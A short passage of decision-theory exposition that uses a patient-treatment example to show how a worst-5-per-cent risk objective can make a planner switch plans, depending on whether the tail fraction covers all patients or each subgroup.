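Whether abandoning the plan is irrational depends partly on which group the tail fraction was meant to cover. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients match model A, 90 match B and 10 match C, and that a doctor can tell only which 100 of them have a warning sign. If those 100 get the risky treatment, the worst 50 results among all 1,000 patients average 0.4, compared with 0 if they get the safe one. The risky treatment is therefore better if the aim was to protect the worst 5 per cent of all patients, and a doctor who switches after seeing the warning sign defeats that aim. But among the 100 patients with the sign, the worst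 five results average −2 under the risky treatment and 0 under the safe one. If the aim was to protect the worst 5 per cent of that group, the original plan was a mistake. The designer should then apply the tail fraction to each group separately from the beginning, so that the agent plans the safe treatment and has no reason to switch.
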